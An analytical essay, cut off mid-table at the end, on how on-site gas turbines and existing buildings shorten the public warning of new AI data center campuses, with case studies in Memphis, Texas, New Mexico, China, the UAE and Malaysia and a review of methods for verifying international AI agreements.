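On-site gas power shortens the warning most when a company also has an empty building to put the chips in. xAI had both at Colossus 2 in Memphis, where the first chips were running less than eight months after crews began clearing land, about half the time New Carlisle and Abilene took. If the company has to put up new buildings, gas saves less time. A gas plant that needs a new pipeline or a contested air permit can take longer than a grid connection.

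### Why companies leave the queue

An AI data center earns about $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of on-site power by Cleanview founder Thomas. At that rate, a 1 GW campus that waits two years for the grid gives up $20 billion to $24 billion in revenue. By comparison, Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, agreed to pay $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW of turbines, or about $1 million per megawatt, which is roughly five weeks of revenue. Fuel and installation cost extra, and revenue isn't profit, but the difference helps explain why companies accept generators that are less efficient than a utility's.

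Long grid waits therefore give less warning than their length suggests. A seven-year wait in northern Virginia, for example, gives the companies in the greatest hurry a strong reason to leave the queue. In Ohio, AEP's utility signed no new data center agreements from March 2023 until its minimum-payment terms took effect in July 2025. Ohio now has more on-site capacity under construction than any other state, with Meta and the data center company EdgeConneX adding 736 MW of gas generation in New Albany. The moratorium probably isn't the only reason, because Ohio also has plentiful gas and a 2025 law that lets the state approve such plants in 45 days without public notice or a hearing.

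On-site power also suits training better than serving customers. A training run saves its progress at intervals, so it can resume after a power failure, while customers lose access to a product as soon as its servers go down. A training campus can start on generators alone and keep them as backup once the grid connection is ready.

### The equipment and how fast it arrives

Only one of the 59 projects in Thomas's survey plans to use heavy-duty turbines, which take several years to get. The others use smaller machines that are second-hand or made in larger numbers.

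| Equipment | Size of each unit | Recent or planned delivery | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted turbine | 16 to 35 MW | As little as 14 days to install | Few available, and high emissions without added controls |
| Permanent aircraft-derived turbine | 34 to 50 MW | About 13 months from first order to completed plant at Abilene | Growing waits for new units |
| Gas engine | 0.45 to 4.5 MW | 8 to 19 months from order to delivery at one West Virginia campus | A large campus needs hundreds |
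| Fuel cell | Small modules | About 7 months from contract to planned start for one 328 MW project | Main maker produces 1 GW a year |

GE Vernova's 14-day figure for its TM2500, a jet-engine turbine on a trailer, covers only installation, not the time it takes to get one. xAI has taken 67 percent of the order book of Solaris, which rents out turbines, and Crusoe's chief executive said his company had bought all the turbines it could get. Crusoe then ordered 29 from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet and has never sold a power plant. Boom expects to deliver the first turbine in 2027. Another supplier, ProEnergy, rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines as 50 MW generators.

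Gas engines work like very large car engines. They start in seconds, and a campus with hundreds of them loses little power when one breaks down. But installing hundreds of machines takes time, and nobody has run engines like these at the scale some developers plan. Monarch, the West Virginia campus, has 2 GW of Caterpillar engines on order at roughly 2 MW each, or about 1,000 machines.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, and emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide (a main ingredient of smog) than turbines. Bloom Energy, the leading maker, planned to double its output to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Even at that rate, the 2.45 GW planned for one campus in New Mexico would take it more than a year to make.

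Most of these plants also need batteries, because a training run's power demand can change faster than a turbine can respond, and all of them need gas. The equipment can also arrive before the data center is ready for it. A Utah campus is due to have 455 MW of engines by the end of 2026, but its buildings won't be ready until 2027.

Abilene is an imperfect example of fast gas power. Crusoe ordered ten aircraft-derived turbines in December 2024 and finished a ten-turbine, 360 MW plant in January 2026, though some of the installed turbines may have come from another manufacturer. By Epoch AI's dates, the first building had already been running for almost four months, presumably on the substation that was already there, so the turbines can't explain why that building gave only 14 months of warning. They may have helped with the third and fourth buildings, which needed about 290 MW and started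 that spring.

### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 made other companies take on-site power seriously. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, moved into an old Electrolux factory in Memphis whose substation supplied just 8 MW. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, mobile gas generators began arriving in June 2024 and the first cluster of chips was running that September. Cleanview calls this four months. Scott (2026) reports in *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* that SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing gives 122 days, which fits these dates if the count starts with site work in May.

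Someone who recognized the project on the first day of work would have had four months of warning, less than a third of what Abilene gave. Gas gained xAI at most eight months for 150 MW of power, because the Memphis utility was supplying that much by May 2025, about eight months after the first cluster started. Thomas estimates that the same facility in Virginia would have had to wait for the grid until 2031, so gas could have saved several years there.

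The utility has since increased the supply to about 300 MW, and xAI has removed most of the turbines. The remaining twelve can produce about 198 MW.

### Colossus 2

xAI used the same approach at a much larger scale for Colossus 2. It started with a building of about a million square feet that dated from 2023, and put the generators a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. Dedicated power lines cross the state border to the chips. As of mid-2026 the campus drew nothing from the public grid.

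Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the stages from satellite and drone images, company filings and its cooling model:

- **February 28, 2025:** crews begin clearing land beside the existing building.
- **September 8, 2025:** there is enough cooling equipment for about 200 MW, but crews haven't finished connecting the turbines.
- **October 19, 2025:** the first cluster is running, with 239 MW of IT power.
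- **April 6, 2026:** IT power reaches 490 MW.
- **June 15, 2026:** IT power reaches 946 MW.

Epoch AI expects 1,531 MW by late February 2027, when it thinks a third building will be complete. The June figure is well over 1 GW of facility power, whether the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2 or 1.4. xAI had projected reaching that level in 12 months. It took nearly 16, still much less time than the two campuses in the earlier comparison that have passed 1 GW.

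| Campus | Power for first phase | First buildings | Clearing to first operation (months) | Clearing to 1 GW (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Mobile gas turbines | Already standing | 8 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | Grid | New | 16 | 25 |
| Abilene | Existing substation | New | 16 | 29 |

SpaceX's filing gives 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2. That count must start long after February, because 91 days before Epoch AI's date is late July 2025, around the time the first turbines arrived in Southaven.

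An outsider can't learn much from cleared land next to a warehouse. Better evidence appeared in May 2025, when a document from the Memphis utility showed that the utility was studying how to supply the site with 260 MW to 1.1 GW. A reader of that document would have had about five months' warning of the first cluster and 13 months' warning of the first gigawatt. At New Carlisle and Abilene, the comparable figures were 14 to 18 months and 27 months.

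### How much of the speed came from gas?

A campus can't run until it has both a finished building and power, so the slower of the two sets the date:

months to first operation = the longer of (building + fitting out) and power supply

The shell of Abilene's first building took about six months to build, and the roofs of New Carlisle's first buildings took about eleven. Colossus 2 already had a shell, and the rest of the work took eight months. The turbines were ready at about the same time. The next table combines these figures with an assumed grid wait of 24 months.

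| | On-site gas | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Existing building | 8 months | 24 months |
| New building | 14 to 19 months | 24 months |

With a new building, Colossus 2 would have started after 14 to 19 months, about the same as the 16 months at New Carlisle and Abilene. The existing building therefore accounts for nearly all of the time saved on the first phase compared with those two campuses. In this example, though, an existing building saves no time if the company has to wait for the grid. Gas saves 5 to 10 months if the company has to put up a building and 16 months if it already has one.

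This also limits how many companies can copy xAI. Large empty buildings with strong floors, a nearby gas supply and room for cooling equipment are scarce, and xAI itself is putting up a new building for the next phase of Colossus 2.

### The turbines outran the permits

Air permits, which earlier looked like one of the best documents for estimating a campus's size, were an unreliable guide in Southaven. The turbines on site had no permit, and the permit described others that had not yet been installed. Opponents, regulators and satellite analysts each reported a different number of turbines.

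| Date | Temporary turbines | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Court filings |
| December 2025 | 27 | The NAACP's lawsuit |
| April 2026 | 33 | Opponents' belief when they sued |
| April to May 2026 | 46 | The state regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| By November 2026 | 69 | Turbines the regulator had allowed |

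The first figure and the June figure come from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Some of the growth is real, since xAI was still adding turbines that spring, but the opponents' count of 33 was already too low when they sued.

The error affects estimates of computing capacity. Cleanview put the 59 turbines at about 1.3 GW, or 22 MW each. At that average, 33 turbines would supply 730 MW and 46 would supply about 1,010 MW. Dividing by 1.4 for cooling and other overheads gives 520 MW of IT power from the opponents' count of 33, 720 MW from the regulator's count of 46 and 930 MW from the satellite count of 59. Only the last figure is close to the 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated a month later, and that figure includes no allowance for spare turbines.

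Mississippi issued a permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1,240 MW. By mid-May xAI hadn't installed any of them. Someone who relied on the permit would have got the final size roughly right, but would have thought the site had no power plant yet, when a slightly larger temporary one was already running there.

Stormwater permits also lagged behind construction. In July 2026, state inspectors found work under way without them at two sites in Southaven, one of them intended for another data center. The work seemed to have begun around the start of the year, about six months earlier, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (Rozier, 2026).

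### Can a company run turbines first and get a permit later?

The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a major new source of air pollution. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines were exempt because they were on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The regulator treated them as mobile and temporary, according to Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. But each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers end to end, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

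The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 to stop it from running turbines without permits. It also wants the court to order pollution controls and impose fines. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources and let the case continue. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that she has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The state regulator says her order doesn't bind it because it isn't a party to the case.

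In June the Justice Department asked to intervene in the lawsuit and have it dismissed, and Brown's court refused in October. The department has appealed the ruling on its role in the case and asked for a pause. To support that request, xAI told the appeals court that the American military uses its Grok model to choose targets, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that on October 23 the department also asked the court to declare that the suit can't go on over the government's objection.

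xAI has had more success with the permanent plant. Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for all 41 turbines after a two-day hearing in November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*.

Fines alone probably wouldn't discourage other companies. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as one violation, xAI would owe at most about $3.4 million a day, while a 1 GW campus earns roughly $27 million to $33 million a day at Thomas's rate. An order to stop running the turbines would be much more serious, since xAI has said its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. If higher courts adopt Brown's reading, companies will have to apply for a permit before they install anything, and outsiders will get back some of the warning they lost at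 Colossus 2.

On November 16, 2026, Texas issued SpaceX an air permit for 35 turbines totaling 750 MW at a campus near the Mexican border that will have no grid connection. Three days earlier, environmental groups had complained that construction had already begun. SpaceX replied that federal law allows such turbines to run for up to a year without a permit. Scott notes that an environmental group obtained the permit through a public records request, so even someone looking for it might not have found it quickly.

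### The New Mexico campus that stalled

On-site gas power didn't speed up Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Oracle and OpenAI plan to use. Its developers wanted to start construction in late 2025 and operate by late 2026, powered entirely by on-site generators, but they ran into difficulties, starting with the air permit.

A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year usually counts as a major source and faces a slower, stricter review. Developers often avoid this by accepting a limit just below the threshold. SpaceX's Texas permit has a limit of 248 tons. Project Jupiter's developers split their plant into two and asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons for the two halves. State officials calculated that the halves could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing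 and moved its decision from April to July.

Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on April 27 and proposed fuel cells instead, which would emit only about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed gas, and Knuhtsen and colleagues show how the pipeline became the bigger obstacle. In March, the state land office refused to let it cross state land. In April, federal staff objected that the pipeline lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. In May, FERC, the federal energy regulator, opened a full review and asked for an analysis of routes that avoid state land. The pipeline company replied that no alternative was workable. Its contract had called for gas delivery by August 15, 2026.

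Pipeline filings can give outsiders a rough estimate of a campus's power. This one was for 400,000 dekatherms a day, and a dekatherm contains about 293 kilowatt-hours of heat:

heat supply = 400,000 × 293 ÷ 24 ≈ 4.9 million kilowatts, or 4.9 GW

Generators that turn 40 to 50 percent of the heat into electricity would produce 2.0 to 2.4 GW, close to the 2.2 GW of turbines in the original plan and the 2.45 GW of fuel cells in the new plan.

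Forecasts for the campus differ by up to two years. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027. Thomas suggests in one place that the first buildings may open by mid-2027 and the rest in 2028, but elsewhere that the project will probably miss its 2027 target altogether. SemiAnalysis expects the first power in 2029. Finished buildings would still have no fuel, so the construction schedule is no reason to prefer the earlier dates. I find SemiAnalysis's forecast more plausible unless Oracle finds another source of power or regulators approve the pipeline unusually fast.

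The state received the air permit applications on November 17, 2025. They would have given about a year of warning on the original schedule, but they gave more than three years if SemiAnalysis is right.

Smaller projects have had similar trouble. Microsoft has a $17.4 billion contract for computing capacity at the cloud company Nebius's New Jersey campus. The capacity is due to arrive in nine stages, seven of which depend on a gas plant that was struggling to get an air permit in mid-2026. A group of roofed tents at Meta's Prometheus campus also had to wait for a gas plant.

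State rules explain part of the difference between these cases and Colossus. Ohio has 45-day approvals, and Wyoming lets developers avoid an 18-month review by choosing an existing industrial park. Five states, most of them with plenty of gas or fast approvals, account for 83 percent of the on-site capacity in Thomas's survey.

### How much on-site power is coming?

By mid-2026, developers of 59 American data centers planned to build about 90 GW of their own generation, but only about 2 GW was running. Two other surveys give different totals for planned capacity.

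| Survey | Date | Area | Planned (GW) | Operating (GW) | Under construction (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | March 2026 | World | 114 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Cleanview | Mid-2026 | United States | 90 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Global Energy Monitor | Mid-2026 | United States | 189 | not given | not given |

The BloombergNEF figures are from Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), and the Global Energy Monitor figures are from Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*. Global Energy Monitor's total had roughly doubled in six months. It includes very early-stage projects, which probably explains much of the gap with Cleanview's figure.

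The construction figures are easier to reconcile. Cleanview's 1.1 GW counts only power plants that crews are visibly building. Counting the planned generation at every campus with any construction under way, Thomas gets about 7.8 GW, close to BloombergNEF's figure. At the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for example, five buildings were going up but none of the 2.58 GW of gas engines had appeared. On-site generators often arrive late in construction, so seeing them is more useful for confirming that a campus is about to start operating than for early warning.

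Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, with the 2027 figure depending on how many projects run into problems like Project Jupiter's. He told Axios that, over the longer term, 20 to 25 percent of all proposed American gas plants will probably operate. If that holds for on-site plants, 18 to 23 GW of Cleanview's 90 GW would operate, or 38 to 47 GW of Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW.

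Many of these plants will give more warning than Colossus did. In mid-2026, sixteen of the projects, totaling 32 GW, had permits but hadn't started building their power plants, so outsiders could read about the generators well before they ran. The evidence that gas shortens warning also comes mostly from one company, since xAI owned three quarters of the capacity operating at the time.

### How many months are lost?

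How much on-site gas shortens the warning depends on what would have delayed the campus without it. Colossus 2 suggests that a company with an empty building and mobile turbines can shorten the warning by about 8 to 13 months for the first chips and 9 to 14 months for the first gigawatt. That leaves roughly five to eight months of warning for the first phase, or four if the company moves as fast as xAI did at Colossus 1.

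On-site gas shortens the warning very little for a new campus with good grid access, because constructing the buildings takes about as long as getting grid power. At Abilene, gas did not shorten the warning for the first building.

On-site gas power could shorten the warning more where finished buildings would otherwise sit idle until a new power plant was ready. At Meta's Hyperion campus, the three buildings due to be powered by Entergy's gas plants were complete in September 2026, 21 months after the public announcement. If Meta had its own generators ready and needed another five to nine months to fit out the buildings, the buildings could start running between February and June 2027. The warning would fall from 49 months to between 26 and 30, which is still more than two years.

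Turbine purchases can restore a little of the lost warning time. SpaceX disclosed in its listing documents that on April 30, 2026, it agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. At Boom's price of $1 million per megawatt, that would be about 2 GW, though turbines that are available immediately probably cost more. The disclosure didn't show where SpaceX would put them, and the location is hard to guess because the turbines are on trailers and can be moved to whichever building is ready first.

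## How visible are campuses outside the United States?

All the warning times so far come from American campuses. Foreign campuses could give less warning if they are built faster, produce fewer public documents, get less attention from trackers, or are deliberately kept secret. Three foreign campuses with dated construction records, in China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Malaysia, provide no evidence of faster construction. Their first AI buildings took slightly longer to build than those at New Carlisle and Abilene.

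| Campus | Land clearing begins | First AI buildings | Months between | IT power at that point (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 | 42 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | June 2023 | By December 2024 | 19 or fewer | 50 |
| OpenAI Stargate UAE | June 2025 | December 2026 (complete) | 18 | 200 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | About 380 |
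| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 239 |

The other three reasons are stronger, but they mostly affect what outsiders can learn about later buildings and whose models run there.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, fills the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia with AI chips of its own design. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. Crews cleared three zones at once, but only two later had enough cooling for AI. Counting every building as an AI building would have overestimated the campus's AI capacity.

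Building 1 was structurally complete in a satellite image from February 24, 2025. In another from June 11, colored marks appeared over some of its cooling fans. Spinning fans leave these marks because the satellite's camera records each color at a slightly different instant. Epoch AI counts the building as running from June 11, though it could have started at any time between the two images. If reports of the 2023 ceremony identified the project as a data center, outsiders had up to 20 months of warning, a little more than at New Carlisle.

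Building 4 was harder to judge because it looked nearly finished in the same February image, with only some cooling towers missing, but didn't start for another 15 months. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above Building 1's towers but not above Building 4's, where a crane was still standing. By May 12, Building 4's fans were moving and cars were parked in front. Building 5 followed in August, bringing the campus to 170 MW of IT power. Fans also spin during testing, so these signs are better evidence that a building has started up than that it is full of chips.

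For Building 2, Epoch AI also had a local government announcement, which reported that the building had completed an "acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and projected a start on December 22. The actual start may have been earlier, because images had shown the structure complete in June and very little construction activity by mid-August.

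Horinger has grown slowly by American standards. It added 128 MW in the 14 months after its first building started, or about 9 MW a month. Colossus 2 added about 88 MW a month over its first eight months.

Horinger also has much less computing capacity than its power suggests. The rule of thumb of 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt would give it 170,000, but Epoch AI estimates 81,000, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. The gap should widen with Building 6, expected in February 2028, which would add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100-equivalents. Judging Chinese campuses by their megawatts therefore overstates their computing capacity. The same inefficiency makes a frontier-scale Chinese campus easier to see, because matching the computing capacity of Colossus 2 with the chips now at Horinger would take about 2.3 GW of IT power.

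### The OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE campus began with as much publicity as any site in the world. The American and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling on May 15, 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 1 GW first phase of a planned 5 GW campus. Crews began clearing land about three weeks later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. On December 8, 2026, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the first two buildings, totaling 200 MW, were complete. The unveiling therefore gave nearly 19 months of warning, or slightly more if the chips were not yet running.

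Epoch AI had forecast December 1 for these buildings, using an image more than a year old and the progress of Khazna's similar data center at Ajman, which was more than a year late. The forecast was good, but it also relied on the developers' schedule. Epoch AI has no image of the cooling equipment, so the 200 MW is a company figure, not an independent estimate.

The next 800 MW is much less certain. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028. If each remaining building takes as long as the first two, crews would have to start the last one by about July 2026 to meet that date. The latest detailed image, from November 2025, shows no clear sign of any of the remaining buildings.

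Chip supply could limit this campus more than construction does. Reported export agreements suggest that G42 (the Emirati company that probably owns the chips), Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Chips like those at Abilene provide about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, so a year's allowance would provide about 255,000, almost exactly what Epoch AI assigns to the first two buildings. The remaining 800 MW is supposed to hold 1.77 million H100-equivalents. Filling it in one year with 100,000 chips would require chips about seven times as powerful as those at Abilene. Unless the allowance grows, American export decisions may be a better indicator than construction of when this campus will reach full capacity.

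### A fast-growing campus in Malaysia

Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore imposed a moratorium on new data centers in 2019, when they were using 7 percent of its electricity. Developers moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, for its cheap land and plentiful energy, which contributed to a data center boom there. Someone monitoring only Singapore would have seen construction stop and missed the growth in Johor.

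Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* follows one Johor campus from land clearing in June 2023 to 50 MW of IT power by the end of 2024, 240 MW in January 2026 and 473 MW in October 2026. The first date comes from the earliest archived copy of a company webpage, so the buildings may have started sooner. Epoch AI inferred the last date from four buildings that looked mostly complete in April, allowing three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity.

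Nusajaya has an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the computing capacity of Horinger. Yet Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips and lists no users. The developer, DayOne, publishes how many megawatts it has in service across Johor, but its customers can stay anonymous.

### How quickly can China and the Gulf add power?

Faster power supply could still shorten the warning time, because campuses would avoid the waits that delay some American ones. China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 49 GW of large plants. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because more than four-fifths of the Chinese total was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity. China also builds transmission lines quickly. A line of more than 2,000 kilometers from Hami,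 in Xinjiang, to Chongqing took about two years to build and was finished in June 2025. The much shorter SunZia line in the United States took more than fifteen years to plan and permit before construction began.

When power is ready first, a campus's opening date depends on the buildings, which took 18 to 20 months at the three foreign campuses. Supplying power quickly would remove waits like the one at Meta's Hyperion, and the long warning that comes with them, but it wouldn't produce a campus in six months.

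The Gulf is a different case, because its grids are small compared with its plans. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the UAE campus, at full size, could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The UAE has added that much capacity before, but its four Barakah reactors, which total 5.6 GW, took from 2012 to 2024 to build. In January 2025, developers announced a newer project that would use solar panels and batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock, with a target of 2027. Even on that schedule, a 5 GW campus would need power projects that outsiders could follow for years.

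Gulf announcements deserve the same suspicion as American ones. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, plans more than 6 GW and says the war with Iran has not delayed it, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). It was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch AI's usual figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 6 GW would cost about $228 billion, so the first round would cover around 1 percent.

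### Fewer permits, more ceremonies

Much of the early evidence on American campuses came from routine paperwork, such as tax documents, rezoning votes and grid planning slides. Rules on publishing these documents vary widely between countries, as Epoch AI points out, so outsiders may not find the same evidence abroad.

Other public information partly makes up for this. Governments that want an AI industry like to advertise it, as they did with ceremonies in Inner Mongolia and Abu Dhabi. Chinese sources have also disclosed some details that American companies usually keep private. For Building 6 at Horinger, Epoch AI could use a reported capacity of 100,000 AI chips and a reported server rack occupancy rate of about 76 percent in the surrounding district.

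Publicity is less useful for predicting expansions. One report suggests that Horinger could grow to 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed the second phase. In the United States, a developer with plans that large would normally have to disclose at least some of them in a zoning or utility filing.

### What trackers miss

Epoch AI's database started in November 2025 with 13 campuses, all American, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It now covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Most are still in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to improve the global balance. The first version left out Nusajaya, even though crews had cleared land there more than two years earlier and evidence of the project was already available.

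The estimate that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity dates from December 3, 2026, and its range of 30 to 79 percent is a 90 percent interval. Epoch AI gets it by comparing the capacity at its sites with the total implied by chip sales. If untracked sites have as much computing per megawatt as tracked ones:

untracked IT power = tracked IT power × (1 − coverage) ÷ coverage

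| Coverage | Untracked IT power (GW) | Equivalent number of New Carlisles |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 4.2 | 4 |
| 46% | 18.4 | 18 |
| 30% | 36.6 | 35 |

Even the lowest estimate of untracked capacity in the interval would fill four campuses the size of New Carlisle, so the database can't rule out a large hidden campus somewhere in the world.

The coverage figure doesn't support the opposite claim either, because untracked capacity isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and misses many smaller than 100 MW, whose combined capacity adds up. Other untracked sites are probably ordinary cloud data centers that nobody has examined yet, including some in the United States. A gigawatt campus is also much more likely to attract attention from reporters and neighbors than a 40 MW building. A large unknown campus is therefore less likely than the 54 percent gap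 suggests, but the odds can't be calculated from the coverage figure alone.

Some of the difficulty of tracking campuses outside the United States arises because analysts are unfamiliar with local designs. In China, for example, a rectangular building often covers the substation, so an analyst trained on open American substations has to look for the cables coming out of the building.

### Secrecy in the Gulf

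War has made the UAE campus harder to watch. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, is based on six unnamed sources. Four expected the project to become a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus, and officials were considering building some of it underground to protect it from missiles. The first phase was to continue at its existing site. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

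The exact location of the Stargate UAE campus was not widely known until Iran's armed forces threatened it in a video in April 2026. Data Center Map now gives addresses and coordinates for data centers in parts of the Middle East only to paying clients (*Stargate UAE*).

Satellite images became scarcer too. In March 2026 the American company Planet Labs, which photographs most of the world's land daily, began delaying images of the Gulf, and by April it was withholding them indefinitely. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) quotes Planet as saying that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images voluntarily. Planet restored its Middle East imagery in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) relayed a New York Times report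 of new American pressure on the companies. By early December they were restricting images again, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

Despite these restrictions, journalists could still get images from Airbus and from Europe's free Copernicus program, though the Copernicus images aren't detailed enough for estimating IT power. Outsiders currently have a better view of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia than of OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's newest detailed image of Horinger is from August 2026, while its newest of the Abu Dhabi campus predates the war.

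None of this secrecy seems intended to hide frontier scaling. The Emirati measures are a response to missiles, and not disclosing customers in Malaysia is ordinary commercial practice, much like Amazon's use of the name Razor5 in Indiana.

### Could a government hide a large data center?

AI development that a state wanted to hide would be harder to detect than any of these campuses. Researchers have considered this case because countries might one day sign agreements limiting AI and want to check one another's compliance.

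Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are fairly optimistic about finding large sites from outside. They expect that commercial satellites can identify specialized cooling equipment, and they consider infrared imaging especially promising because the heat from so many chips is hard to hide. Energy monitoring could reveal a site's size, since electricity use gives a rough estimate of computing, but they warn that coarse energy data may catch only large violations. They also expect outside monitoring to be less effective if a state disguises a site's purpose or splits its chips among many small sites.

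A campus is also easier to detect in national energy data when the country uses less electricity. If 5 GW is a quarter of the UAE's demand, a 1 GW campus is about 5 percent of it, enough to stand out in national figures. China's demand peaked at about 1,500 GW in July 2025, so the same campus would be less than a tenth of 1 percent. To detect it, observers would need local grid readings, which are much harder to get.

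Infrared has a similar weakness. It can reveal that a building gives off a lot of heat, but factories and power plants do too, so analysts would still need other evidence of what is inside.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that looking for secret data centers is the best approach. They would rather track the chips, because few companies can make them and because developers may learn to train one model across many sites. They worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips, which at Abilene's ratio of power to chips would need only about 10 MW of IT power. The Federation of American Scientists focused on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones can be inside existing buildings and may be hard to identify from above.

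Chip purchases give later warning than land clearing. Companies usually buy chips only near the end of construction, whereas cleared land is visible a year and a half before a building starts. Records of chip sales are better for checking how much computing a country has than for detecting the next campus early, unless the observer can also see orders placed long in advance.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat finding hidden data centers and checking declared ones as separate tasks. They class satellite images and other public information as less robust supplements. To find undeclared sites, they put more weight on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, though they admit it is unclear how well these three work.

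These judgments come from published research and expert interviews, not from trials against a hidden data center. Scher and Thiergart also caution that the campuses now being built openly could be a poor guide to what violators of a ban on large training runs would build. Without restrictions, developers have good reason to train at a few very large campuses, but a ban would give violators a reason to use smaller, scattered sites.

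### Construction in one country, models from another

American export controls limit which chips companies can ship to China, but Chinese developers can rent chips in data centers elsewhere and use them remotely. By late 2025, Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training models in Southeast Asia this way.

If a Chinese developer rents a data center in Malaysia, the cleared land, substations and company announcements are in Malaysia, but the resulting model belongs to the Chinese developer. Counting campuses by country would then understate the computing available to Chinese developers and overstate Malaysia's role in frontier AI. The error could be large. If a Chinese developer rented a quarter of Nusajaya, it would have about 146,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the capacity of Horinger. There is no public evidence that one does. DayOne began as the international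 business of GDS, a Chinese data center company, but that doesn't show who its tenants are.

Companies from other countries also use campuses abroad. OpenAI is due to use the campus in Abu Dhabi, and Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as one of two users of Lake Mariner, a campus in New York State. Oracle's data center in Batam, Indonesia, roughly doubled its computing capacity in spring 2026, to about 84,000 H100-equivalents, but no user is listed for it.

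A new tenant may give no physical warning. If a Chinese AI developer took over half of a running campus in Johor, nobody would have to clear land, order a transformer or apply for a permit. Outsiders would have to learn of it from a contract, a company filing or someone who worked there.

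## What does a campus's power supply reveal about the models trained there?

A campus's power supply is a good guide to its computing capacity and a rough guide to the largest model a developer could train there. It reveals little about how capable that model will be or which company will train it.

### From 1 GW to a number of chips

Suppose a campus has 1 GW of facility power and uses Nvidia's GB200 chips. If facility power is 1.2 times IT power, the computing equipment gets 833 MW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much IT power each type of chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and the network.

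| Chip | IT power per chip (W) | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688 |
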